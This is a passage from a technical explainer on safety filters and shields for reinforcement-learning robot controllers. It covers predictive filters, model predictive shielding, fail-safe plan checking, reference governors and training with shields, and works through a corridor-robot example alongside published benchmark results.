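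where F is the model, N the number of steps in the plan, and the terminal set a control-invariant set that the designer knows already. "At rest inside the corridor" is a typical choice. Only the first action has to resemble the policy's. The rest of the plan serves to show that the machine could still reach the terminal set. The filter applies u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step.

The guarantee depends on recursive feasibility, as in tube MPC. The rest of the old plan, plus one more step inside the terminal set, is a feasible solution to the next planning problem, whatever the policy requests next. With disturbances, the designer also has to tighten the limits along the plan.

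Suppose the corridor filter plans in steps of 0.1 s and assumes that the floor always pushes towards the wall. With a horizon of eight steps, it outputs −1.0 m/s² in response to the policy's request. This is slightly stricter than −0.98 because the plan has to hold its last braking command for a full step. With a horizon of five steps, no plan can stop a robot moving faster than 5 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75 m/s, so the filter would have no solution for the robot in the example or for one moving at 1 m/s on the centre line. A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If the set contained all states that pass the stopping-distance test, a single step would be enough.

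A predictive safety filter must solve an optimization problem with N times as many variables as the quadratic program, and for a nonlinear machine the problem is usually not convex. The solver may therefore fail to find a plan within the control interval even if one exists. The machine can then fall back on the previous plan, provided that the disturbance has stayed within the assumed bounds. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the method to cars near their physical limits, for both autonomous and assisted driving. The paper also notes that practical demonstrations of earlier methods often used small or nearly linear systems, operating well away from their physical limits.

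A small departure from the model can leave the filter without a solution. Suppose the robot in the example brakes at 0.98 m/s² while the floor pushes at 0.7 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s². After one step, it needs 1.014 m to stop in the worst case, so no plan satisfies the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second planning problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. They prove that, under the paper's assumptions, this brings the system back towards the states from which the original filter works. For the robot, this would mean braking hard and returning to normal operation if the floor's push weakens.

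### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaces the optimization with a simulation. At each control step the shield

1. simulates one step of the policy,
2. simulates the backup controller from the resulting state for up to N steps,
3. applies the policy's action if the simulated machine reaches a known invariant set without breaking a limit, and the backup controller's action otherwise.

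A state that passes the test in the second step is recoverable. Safety follows by induction, as in the Simplex architecture, because the shield accepts an action only if it leads to another recoverable state, and otherwise the backup controller continues along a route already known to be safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same argument.

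The check takes at most N + 1 simulated steps. The corridor robot needs 1.15 s to stop from 1.73 m/s, the highest speed that the stopping-distance test permits on the centre line, so twelve steps of braking are enough. If the check does not finish in time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup controller, which is still safe. Because the check starts from one actual state, it can also include obstacles that the machine has just detected. A proof in advance would have to cover every arrangement of obstacles.

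Bastani assumes known, deterministic dynamics, accurate perception and a start inside the invariant set. When there is a disturbance, one simulated run is generally not enough, but it is enough in the corridor because the worst-case floor always pushes the robot towards the wall it is approaching. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances.

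The backup controller combines a recovery policy, which brings the machine close to a safe resting state, such as a walking robot standing upright, with an equilibrium controller, which keeps it there. Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof. The recovery policy may itself come from RL, and if it is poor, fewer states pass the check and the shield intervenes more often, but the machine remains safe. For machines that fall over when left alone, Bastani uses a linear feedback law as the equilibrium controller and computes a region around the resting state in which that law keeps the machine safe. The computation works for polynomial dynamics. For machines with other dynamics, he uses a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee then no longer holds.

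The quality of the backup controller also determines how fast the machine may go. If the corridor robot's backup controller braked at only 1 m/s², a floor pushing against the braking would reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², and the stopping distance would rise from v²/3 to v². The speed limit on the centre line would fall from 1.73 to 1 m/s, and the robot in the example would already be unrecoverable.

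Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify a more general reason why shields are cautious. The shield tests whether the backup controller would succeed, not whether the policy would. It may therefore take over from a policy that is about to steer round an obstacle, because the backup controller could only have braked. They also prove that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, which approves longer stretches of the policy's plan.

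### Full braking or the smallest change

When the policy in the example outputs +2 m/s², model predictive shielding substitutes −2 m/s², while a shield that makes the smallest change substitutes −0.98 m/s². The next table shows six steps under each shield. The policy outputs +2 m/s² at every step, both shields use the worst-case stopping-distance test, and the floor is actually level.

| Step | Full braking: command (m/s²) | Offset after step (m) | Smallest change: command (m/s²) | Offset after step (m) |
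|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.69 | −0.98 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.76 | −1.41 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.81 | −1.40 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.84 | −1.38 | 0.90 |
| 5 | +2 | 0.87 | −1.34 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.90 | −1.28 | 0.97 |

Full braking slows the robot to 0.2 m/s in four steps. The policy's action then passes the test, the robot accelerates, and the next action fails again. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, wears out motors and shakes the load. Changing the action only as much as needed to pass the test produces a steady, moderate deceleration and lets the robot come closer to the wall, where the policy was steering it.

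But the smallest change leaves no safety margin whenever the policy proposes an action that would use it all up. If the floor pushes the robot at 0.7 m/s² during the first step, above the assumed 0.5 m/s², the robot that braked at 0.98 m/s² then needs 1.014 m to stop in the worst case. The robot that braked fully needs 0.946 m and is still safe. A designer who distrusts the model can keep the smallest change but have the shield treat the wall as a few centimetres closer than it is.

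Both shields also depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a safety filter needs a correct optimization, fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrections, and a fallback when the optimization fails. At 1 m/s, a position reading that is 50 ms old is off by 5 cm, about 70% of the robot's 7 cm margin in the example.

A backup controller can also supply the barrier function for a smallest-change shield. The backup barrier function, which Kim, Menon and colleagues include in their comparison, simulates the backup controller for T seconds and takes the smallest margin that occurs:

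h(x) = min(smallest safety margin during the simulation, margin inside the terminal set at time T)

If the backup controller brakes fully and the simulation includes the worst floor, the first of these margins is 1 − e − v²/3 for a robot approaching the left wall. The simulation reproduces the stopping-distance formula without a separate derivation. The quadratic program also requires the effect of a change in the present command on the simulated run, which follows from the derivatives of the equations of motion. In theory, the program always has a solution inside the safe set, because the backup controller's own command satisfies every constraint.

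### Learning the backup controller

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) starts from this construction. The construction's main weakness is that engineers usually design the backup controller by hand, and it recovers from only a small part of the safe region. The paper's method, PS2-RL, trains the backup controller by RL instead.

In the first phase, they construct a small base set around an equilibrium, such as driving straight along the lane or hovering, and a linear controller that provably keeps the system inside it. They then train a policy to reach the base set. A run that arrives safely after N steps receives a reward of βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, and any other run receives nothing. With the β of 0.92 used for driving, the reward is 0.43 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.19 after 20, so the policy learns to arrive quickly. The policy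 needs no certificate, because any state from which it fails is left out of the safe set.

In the second phase, Yun and colleagues freeze this backup controller and train the task policy. The quadratic program is the last layer of the policy's network. Because the program's solution is differentiable, the learning algorithm can compute how a change in the preceding layer's output alters the action the machine executes.

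The first test of the method was simulated lane keeping. The vehicle is a unicycle model whose state variables are lateral position, speed and heading. It can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and turn at up to 1 rad/s, and the controller runs 20 times a second. The reference trajectory lasts 20 s and swings 2.5 m to either side at a desired speed of 5 m/s. The lane limit is 1.8 m and the heading limit is 60 degrees, so the vehicle cannot follow the reference without breaking a limit. The reward includes only the tracking error and a small penalty for control effort, so leaving the lane to follow the reference increases it.

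Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times with different random seeds and tested each trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The lateral error below is the root-mean-square distance from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the ten training runs.

| Method | Episodes without violation | Lateral error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 |
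| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 |
| Barrier function from sum-of-squares | 100% | 1.75 |
| Penalty of 1,000 per violating step | 100% | 1.11 |
| Penalty of 1 per violating step | 1.8% | 0.53 |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 |

By simple geometry, a vehicle that follows the reference perfectly up to the lane limit and waits there until the reference returns would have a lateral error of 0.35 m, the lowest possible without leaving the lane. A vehicle that never leaves the centre line would have an error of 1.77 m. PS2-RL with the learned backup is therefore fairly close to the optimum, while the policy with the sum-of-squares barrier function hardly follows the reference at all. Yun and colleagues attribute this poor tracking to the small safe set that the barrier function certifies.

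Comparing the two versions of PS2-RL isolates the effect of the backup controller. The learned controller recovers from 33% of the tested states within one second, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. Using the learned controller also reduces the lateral error by almost half but raises the speed error from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s; the reward weights lateral errors much more heavily. In a separate test with a three-second horizon, the learned controller's safe set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set, which Yun and colleagues computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They made this comparison only at 5 m/s.

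Model predictive shielding had violations in 2.2% of episodes, although Bastani proved that none can happen if the simulation is exact and the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. Yun and colleagues suspect chattering near the lane limit, but chattering alone cannot cause violations when both conditions hold. The second condition may have failed, because all methods started from states that the backup controller of PS2-RL could recover from, and model predictive shielding used a different recovery policy. The violations are therefore weak evidence against the method, though they do show how easily an implementation can fail to meet one of the proof's assumptions.

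In the second test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables was given a vertical loop to follow, the top of which was half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. PS2-RL again had no violations, and its position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m for the hand-designed backup, 1.99 m for model predictive shielding and 3.71 m for a high-order barrier function. The barrier function's condition restricts only the thrust, so that shield could not make the drone tilt away from the ceiling.

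The quadratic program is still needed after training because the network learns to rely on its corrections. When Yun and colleagues removed the program from the best quadrotor policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in every episode, by an average of 0.49 m at the worst point. When they added the program to a policy trained without it, the drone stayed below the ceiling in every episode, but training with the program reduced the tracking errors by a further 41 to 45%.

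On one graphics processor, each decision took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor, well within the quadrotor's 20 ms control interval. Including two walls as well as the ceiling raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 ms.

The 100% figures are weak evidence of how the shield would perform on a real vehicle, because the simulated machines obeyed exactly the equations that the shield used, without disturbances or sensor errors. A violation would have indicated a software error or too coarse a check. The program tests the backup run only at discrete moments, and the proof covers the time between them only if the controller is fast enough. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on perception, and hardware tests to future work. Their current guarantee also does not cover the corridor's sloping floor.

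## Checking whole plans before they are executed

A policy can propose a trajectory for the next second or two, or a few numbers that define one, and let a tracking controller produce the motor commands. The shield checks the whole plan before the machine starts to execute it, and approves, repairs or rejects it. The policy can decide a few times a second while the tracking controller and the shield run much faster. Moving obstacles also become easier to handle, because the shield can compare the planned position at each moment with where the obstacles may be then.

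### The algorithm and its proof

The robot always holds an approved plan that ends in a fail-safe trajectory, a stored manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. While it carries out one stretch of this plan, the software prepares the next:

1. The policy proposes a trajectory that starts where the current stretch will end according to the plan.
2. The planner appends a fail-safe trajectory that takes the robot from the end of the proposal to a standstill.
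3. The shield computes the space that the robot might occupy at each time t, O(t) = p(t) ⊕ E(t) ⊕ B. Here p(t) is the planned position, E(t) the possible tracking error and B the robot's body.
4. It computes H(t), the space that people and obstacles might occupy at the same time.
5. If O(t) and H(t) never overlap before the robot is at rest, the robot commits to the new plan. If they do overlap, or the check does not finish in time, it executes the fail-safe trajectory approved in the previous round.

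In practice, the shield computes both sets over short time intervals instead of at single moments, because a fast robot could otherwise pass through a thin obstacle between two checks.

The proof uses the same induction as model predictive shielding, applied to whole plans. The robot starts at rest in a safe place. After every check, it has either a new plan that is safe all the way to its final stop or the old plan, which the shield has already checked.

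The induction must account for tracking error and for outdated predictions. The planner works ahead of time, so it has to start each plan from the planned state, not the measured one, and the tracking error carries over from one plan to the next. In the corridor, the error still stays within 0.125 m because it obeys the same equation whatever the reference is. The shield approved the fail-safe trajectory using an earlier prediction of H(t), so that prediction must still hold when the robot needs to brake. A person who steps out of a doorway that the sensors could not see into invalidates the proof, unless the shield's prediction allowed for somebody being there.

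Standing still must also be safe. It usually is for a robot on a factory floor, but a drone needs to hover or land instead of stopping.

### How much clear space a plan needs

So far the corridor robot's forward motion has looked after itself. Suppose it now drives forward at 2 m/s, with the same motors, disturbance and tracking error in that direction as sideways. It can count on 1.5 m/s² of braking, and a new plan takes effect after 0.1 s. To stop before a fixed obstacle it needs

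2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 1.5) + 0.125 = 1.66 m

of clear space ahead. This is slightly optimistic. The feedback law can demand 0.64 m/s² for itself, so a strict tube calculation would plan to brake at only 1.36 m/s², which gives 1.80 m.

If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the required space rises to 3.95 m. The robot needs 0.1 + 2/1.5 = 1.43 s to stop, and in that time the person covers 2.29 m. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

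| Assumption changed | Fixed obstacle (m) | Approaching person (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 3.95 |
| No tracking error | 1.53 | 3.83 |
| Delay of 4 ms instead of 100 ms | 1.47 | 3.61 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s² | 0.99 | 2.22 |
| Robot speed of 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s | 0.56 | 1.79 |
| Person's speed of 2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s | 1.66 | 4.52 |

The tracking error is hard to bound, but it accounts for only 3% of the 3.95 m. More than half comes from the assumption that the person keeps walking straight at the robot until it has stopped. Most people would slow down or step aside, but a shield that relied on this would no longer be provably safe. Stronger brakes and lower speeds help most because they let the robot stop sooner, which gives the person less time to come closer.

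The robot therefore seems overly cautious. If a person is standing still 3 m away, a robot moving at 2 m/s could stop well short of them, but the shield rejects a plan to approach at that speed because the person might start walking. At that distance, it would approve a speed of at most about 1.6 m/s.

### Robot arms near people

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff) applies the algorithm to a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a table where a person is working. Every 200 ms, the policy chooses a new target position for the joints, and a planner computes the intended trajectory towards it. Every 4 ms, the shield checks a plan consisting of the next step of this trajectory and a fail-safe stop after it. Each check takes 0.5 ms on average.

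Two simplifications make this speed possible. The fail-safe trajectory follows the same path as the intended one and changes only the timing, so there is no new route to plan. The shield also encloses the person's limbs and the robot arm's links in capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. Two capsules overlap only if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, which is quick to test. The person's capsules grow with time to allow for any joint moving in any direction at up to 2 m/s, a figure from a safety standard for machinery.

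The intended motion is limited to an acceleration of 2 rad/s², but the fail-safe trajectory may use the arm's physical limit of 10 rad/s². With the published jerk limits included, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s stops in 0.23 s under the fail-safe limits, compared with 1.13 s under the intended motion's limits. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.45 m in the shorter time and 2.27 m in the longer one, so the arm can work close to a person only because it can brake hard in an emergency.

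Safety here means the arm is at rest before anyone can touch it, so a person walking into a stationary arm does not count as a violation.

In one experiment the arm had to reach random targets. About 20% of episodes included a dangerous collision without the shield, and none did with it. Both versions reached the target in about 65% of episodes. With the shield, the person walked into the stationary arm in about 10% of episodes, and about 25% timed out, mostly because the person blocked the way. In the other experiment the shortest route led through the person. The shielded policy learned to go around, while the unshielded one never learned to reach the target and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

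The lack of dangerous collisions was expected from the proof, so the success rates are the more informative result. They show that the arm can still be useful under a worst-case model of human motion, at least with a single recorded human movement whose position and starting time varied a little. The proof requires position measurements with a known error bound and assumes that the arm follows its trajectory exactly, so E(t) is zero. Thumm and Althoff point to an existing method for adding the tracking error and leave tests on a real arm to future work.

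Kiemel and Kröger apply the same principle to robot arms with limits on the position, speed, acceleration, jerk and torque of each joint. They call the stored manoeuvre an alternative safe behaviour. At each decision step, a physics simulator runs the motion proposed by the network, followed by braking. If the simulated arm breaks no limit and hits nothing, the real arm executes the proposed motion. Otherwise, it brakes using the manoeuvre tested one step earlier. A single simulated run replaces the reachable set, so the induction is exact only if the real arm moves as the simulated one did.

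### Choosing from a family of plans

Computing reachable sets during the run takes a lot of computation for a complicated machine. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does most of this work in advance. The policy can choose only from a continuous family of trajectories that all end in braking, and it selects one by setting a few parameters. Before training, the software computes a planning reachable set, which describes the space that each trajectory covers, and an error reachable set, which describes how far the machine may stray from it. During the run, the shield combines the two sets for the chosen parameters and checks the result against the obstacles.

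If the policy's choice is unsafe, the shield searches for other parameters that pass the check. Suppose the corridor robot's policy chooses only the lateral offset at which to pass the parked trolley, and the trolley blocks all offsets below 0.6 m. With a tracking error of up to 0.125 m on either side, the safe offsets run from 0.725 to 0.875 m. If the policy chooses 0.65 m, the shield can change this to 0.725 m and the robot still gets past. A shield that could only reject plans would have stopped the robot behind the trolley. If the shield doesn't find a safe choice in time, the robot carries out the braking part of its previous plan.

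A policy restricted to a family of trajectories can never use a manoeuvre outside that family, even a safe one. But the restriction also means that the search for a repair covers only a few parameters instead of every possible trajectory.

Shao and colleagues prove by induction that the robot never collides, provided that the error reachable set contains every tracking error. They estimate this set by sampling, so the induction is rigorous but depends on an estimate. They tested the method on simulated machines, including a car and a drone. As Thumm and Althoff note, the method covers only static obstacles, for which H(t) never grows.

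### Reference governors

The classical ancestor of these methods is the reference governor, which control engineers have studied since around 1990. It sits between whoever chooses the reference, such as a human operator, and an existing tracking controller. Let d be the desired reference and s the one that the governor last passed on. At each step it passes on

s + κ(d − s)

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the system would never break a limit if the reference then stayed constant forever. The value κ = 0 is always allowed, because it means keeping the old reference, and the governor has already checked that. "Hold the last reference" is thus the fail-safe trajectory, and the induction is the same as above.

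In the corridor, a policy might output a sudden sideways shift of 0.8 m. The feedback law from the planning section multiplies the offset by 4, so it would command 3.2 m/s², which is more than the motors can deliver. After reserving 0.64 m/s² for the disturbance, the governor has 1.36 m/s² available, so it passes on only 1.36/4 = 0.34 m of the shift. As the robot starts to move, the commanded acceleration drops and the governor can pass on more. If it acts every 0.1 s, the reference rises to 0.46, 0.58 and 0.72 m and reaches the full 0.8 m after 0.4 s. If the policy output a shift of 0.95 m, the governor would cap the reference at 0.875 m, because the disturbance could push the robot from there to the wall.

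This gives a proof for a known model with a bounded disturbance, and engineers do not have to change the tracking controller. But this kind of governor can only delay or shorten a request, so it cannot steer round a trolley. Holding a constant reference also does not protect against a person walking towards the robot. Newer methods replace the constant reference with a manoeuvre and the fixed limits with constraints based on predicted obstacles.

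### Gatekeeper

The algorithm above tests a proposal of fixed length, whereas Gatekeeper searches for how much of a proposal is safe to execute. It takes the first T seconds of the proposed trajectory, adds a backup manoeuvre starting from that point, and tests the combination for several values of T. It then commits to a safe combination, usually the one with the largest T.

Suppose the policy proposes driving the corridor robot at 2 m/s towards a trolley 5 m ahead and swerving at the last moment. Braking takes 1.33 m and the tracking error another 0.125 m, so the robot can follow the proposal for (5 − 1.33 − 0.125)/2 = 1.77 s before it must brake. If gatekeeper tries multiples of half a second, it commits to 1.5 s of the proposal followed by braking. The robot then brakes after 1.5 s and stops in front of the trolley, unless a later check approves the swerve before then.

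Naveed and colleagues, whose definition of a tube the planning section used, adapt this scheme to a machine that has to learn unknown parameters on the way to its goal. Their backup is a cautious trajectory all the way to the goal, with a tube around it, so a rejected proposal does not end the mission. The candidates are detours that reveal more about the parameters. Each must rejoin the backup after a multiple of a fixed time, and it is valid only if a tube around it stays inside the tightened limits. It must also fit the budget:

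cost so far + cost of the remaining backup + extra cost of the detour ≤ B

Among the detours that pass both tests, the planner takes the one with the highest score exp(−λT)·Δw, where T is the length of the detour, Δw is the predicted reduction in uncertainty and λ is a constant that favours shorter detours. With λ = 0.5 per second, a two-second detour that removes 0.3 units of uncertainty scores 0.11 and a four-second detour that removes 0.5 units scores 0.07, so the planner takes the shorter one. If no detour passes, the machine follows the backup for the shortest interval and tries again.

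The score does not affect safety, because the planner scores only detours that have already passed the tube test. A learned policy could therefore propose the detours, or choose among them, without weakening the proof.

### A filter for a drifting car

Some recent designs correct plans without keeping a verified fail-safe trajectory in reserve, so the inductive safety argument no longer applies to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) studies a drifting car, for which a fail-safe manoeuvre is hard to find. The car slides through a bend with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. Braking reduces the grip available for the sideways force that holds the car in the bend, so braking fully is not obviously safe.

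Their policy acts as a planner. Ten times a second it chooses the curvature that the car should follow and an estimate of the road's friction. A predictive safety filter, of the type described in the previous section, adjusts the curvature before a model predictive controller turns it into steering and drive force. The filter plans ten curvatures ahead and minimizes

10(κ₀ − κ_policy)² + the sum of the squared changes in curvature

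subject to a lateral error below 1.5 m and a heading error below 0.2 rad. Because of the second term, the filter may also smooth a curvature that was already safe.

In simulation, the filter reduced the mean lateral error by 26% and the mean heading error by 42% compared with the same kind of policy trained and run without it. On the training track, the root-mean-square lateral error was 0.13 m, compared with 0.36 m for a conventional predictive planner. On three new tracks, it was 0.26 to 0.39 m, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 m for the planner.

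These are good tracking results, but the filter does not guarantee that the car stays within its limits. Early in training the car still developed large lateral errors, and episodes ended when the error exceeded 5 m, more than three times what the filter permits. The formulation allows this in several ways. It treats the car's speed, sideslip and rate of turn as constant over the planning horizon, which is least accurate when a drift is going wrong. The policy's friction estimate reaches the controller without passing through the filter. The plan also does not have to end in a state from which the car can continue safely. For example, it may end with the car 1.4 m off the line and pointing 0.2 rad further outwards. At the training speed of 16.7 m/s, the car then moves outwards at 3.3 m/s and crosses the limit 0.03 s later, too soon for any permitted curvature to prevent it.

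### Projecting plans onto a reachable set

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, repair the plans of a highway driving policy. Here the "reachable set" is the space that the car could reach by some choice of steering and acceleration without hitting anything, and the plan has to stay inside it. This differs from the robot arm's reachable set, which was the space that the arm might enter despite its plan, all of which the shield had to keep clear.

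The policy chooses a lateral target position, and the software draws a polynomial curve to it. It then goes through the curve step by step. Where the lateral position l is outside the permitted range, the software replaces it by the nearest permitted value,

max(min(l, l_max), l_min)

and computes a new polynomial through the corrected point. It treats the forward speed in the same way.

A correction at one point changes the whole curve, including parts that have already passed the check. Suppose the corridor robot's policy plans a smooth shift of 0.8 m, and the permitted set requires an offset of at least 0.35 m halfway through and at most 0.6 m at the end. The original curve has an offset of 0.4 m at the halfway point, which is allowed. The correction at the end scales the whole curve down so that it finishes at 0.6 m, which reduces the halfway offset to 0.3 m, below the minimum. A second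 check of the finished curve would find this error, but the published procedure does not include one.

An optimizer then smooths the corrected plan. It turns each limit g ≤ 0 into a penalty q₁·exp(q₂g), where q₁ and q₂ are constants. Because the penalty is finite, the optimizer can still cross a limit if doing so reduces the rest of the objective enough. In one highway example, smoothing cut the maximum jerk from 6 to 4 m/s³ and the maximum curvature by 73%. In a test with a fixed obstacle, the plan kept 4.4 m from the obstacle's centre and took 0.098 s to compute, compared with 3.9 m and 0.072 s for a quadratic program. The car also merged into recorded motorway traffic without a collision. These are single scenarios chosen to illustrate the method, so they provide little evidence of how often it fails.

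The method also predicts a normal distribution for the position of each other vehicle and excludes the region where that vehicle is likely to be. The confidence level falls as the prediction reaches further ahead. With the example constants in the paper, the boundary lies 2.7 standard deviations from the expected position at the start but only about 1.0 after two seconds. Under the predicted distribution, the vehicle then has a 15% chance of being beyond the boundary on that side. This approach keeps the car from getting stuck in dense traffic, where worst-case predictions would soon fill every lane. But a plan inside the set is only unlikely to cause a collision, not certain to avoid one, and the paper does not derive a limit on the total risk.

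### Splicing a safe motion into a humanoid's reference

For a humanoid robot, the safety of a motion may depend on its target. Punching a ball and punching a person can require almost the same movement. *CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots in which a neural network, called a generator, turns a written command into a whole-body reference motion. A learned tracking policy then carries out the motion.

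Their filter contains rules in plain language, such as one against striking a person. For each rule the generator produces an unsafe example x_unsafe and a safe version x_safe of the requested motion. The margin of a proposed motion x is

m(x) = −(x − x_safe)·(x_unsafe − x_safe) / |x_unsafe − x_safe|

The value m is zero at the safe version of the motion and becomes more negative as the motion moves towards the unsafe version. The filter uses m as a barrier function and corrects the motion with a quadratic program while the generator is still producing it. A rule applies only if the command suggests the forbidden act or the camera detects someone whom the rule protects.

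A separate shield works during execution. Suppose a person walks into view after the robot has started to punch a ball. This activates a new rule, and the shield checks the rest of the reference for the first part that violates it. If there is a violation, the shield keeps the next few frames of the reference, then blends them into a safe continuation aligned with the robot's current position and heading. The tracking policy then follows the edited reference.

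In tests with four generators and 2,688 motion clips, the filter reduced dangerous movements by 90% for three generators and by 80% for the fourth. It preserved between 88% and 100% of harmless motions, counting as preserved those that it moved closer to their safe version. The correct rule activated in every case, but the benchmark supplied the filter with the contents of the scene, so this result does not measure how often a camera would miss a person. On a real Unitree G1, the filter blocked punches at a person and allowed the same punch at a pillar. When a person appeared during a strike, the shield redirected the motion and the robot did not complete the strike.

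Yang and colleagues prove that each correction has a solution and that an exact solution never makes a nonnegative margin negative. Their solver is approximate, however, and leaves a small part of any violation in place. The theorem also concerns only the margin, which measures how closely a motion resembles an example of violence, so a motion with a margin of zero can still hit somebody.

The arm's shield checks a stop before the arm begins to move, so the stop is known in advance to work. The humanoid's shield starts its safe continuation only after the danger appears. No theorem covers this switch, and nothing else shows that the robot can make it before the fist arrives. On the G1, the filter corrects only the pose and leaves the route to the generator, so it would not stop the robot from walking into someone. Yang and colleagues plan to extend it to the route.

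## Training with the shield on or adding it afterwards

A shield gives the same guarantee whether or not the policy trained with it, because the proof doesn't depend on the policy. Training with the shield on does affect how well the machine does its job, how much damage it does while learning, and what happens if somebody later switches the shield off.

Adding the shield afterwards is simpler. Crashes in simulation do no damage, and the policy can learn from them how the machine behaves beyond its limits. Engineers can also change the shield without retraining. But the policy has never learned where the shield will intervene. In the corridor, a policy trained to hurry past the trolley may rely on speeds that the stopping-distance test forbids. The shield then brakes the robot and leaves it moving slowly close to the wall, a state that was rare in training. If the policy outputs the same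 command again, the shield corrects it again. Yun and colleagues' drone stayed below its ceiling with either arrangement, but it tracked its loop much better when the shield had been active in training.

On a real machine, the shield has to be active during training because a single bad command could wreck the machine. The policy then also gets practice in the states where the shield leaves it. The drawback is that the shield changes the learning problem. The policy now controls a shielded robot, on which two very different outputs can have exactly the same effect.

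### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shielded learning methods by how they deal with unsafe actions. Masking restricts the policy to safe actions, as a pre-shield does. Replacement and projection are kinds of post-shield. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fail-safe controller's command, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the policy's output.

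The corridor grid shows how these differ for a learner. At (0, 1) the robot is on the centre line and moving left, and the shield blocks the action +1. If the policy chooses −1, 0 and +1 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the robot executes each action with the following probability.

| Method | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 45% | 55% | 0% |
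| Replacement by full braking | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Projection | 20% | 80% | 0% |

All four shielded versions are equally safe, but the learner gathers different experience from each. Projection replaces every blocked action with one on the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries actions on the edge far more often than those inside it. Random replacement picks from all the safe actions instead, which helps exploration but makes it harder to exploit what the policy has already learned.

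Masking is easy with a list of actions and awkward with a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose to squeeze the full range of outputs into the safe range:

executed = safe minimum + (output − minimum) × (safe width / full width)

For the robot at 0.6 m moving left at 1 m/s, the previous calculation gave a safe range from −2 to −0.98 m/s². An output of +2 becomes −0.98, and 0 becomes −1.49. Different outputs still produce different accelerations, but the acceleration a given output produces depends on the state. The published version also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. No such box exists here, because the full range is centred on 0 and an acceleration of 0 is unsafe.

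### Which action to store

A learning algorithm learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). When the policy outputs +2 and the shield executes −0.98, the designer has to decide which action to record. Recording the proposed action accurately describes the shielded robot, which brakes moderately when the policy outputs +2. If the designer records the executed action instead, the data accurately describe the robot itself, but the algorithm learns nothing about what happens when the policy outputs +2.

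The better choice depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an on-policy method, so it assumes the current policy produced the recorded actions. If the policy's outputs scatter around +2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an action of −0.98 is six standard deviations away, so the policy would almost never produce it. Off-policy methods, such as twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions the current policy didn't produce.

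The designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield corrects the policy. In principle this doesn't lower the return of a well-trained policy, because the policy can propose the corrected actions itself and produce the same run without a penalty. During training, however, random exploration near the edge of the safe set triggers the penalty, so the policy may learn to stay further from the edge than it needs to. A fourth option is to store two records for each correction, the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action without one.

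### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on an inverted pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables and has to hover at a fixed point despite small random disturbances. All methods used the same control-invariant set, so the comparison concerns only how they corrected actions. The researchers trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

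The shielded drones never violated the safety limits, in training or afterwards. The next table gives the results of 30 test episodes for the three algorithms with continuous actions. Each cell contains the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the intervention rate. The first row gives the violation rate instead of the intervention rate, since nothing intervened. All the methods stored the proposed action.

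| Method | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 (94% violations) | −0.90 (95% violations) | −0.88 (96% violations) |
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Fail-safe replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| Fail-safe replacement, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.20 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |
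| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |

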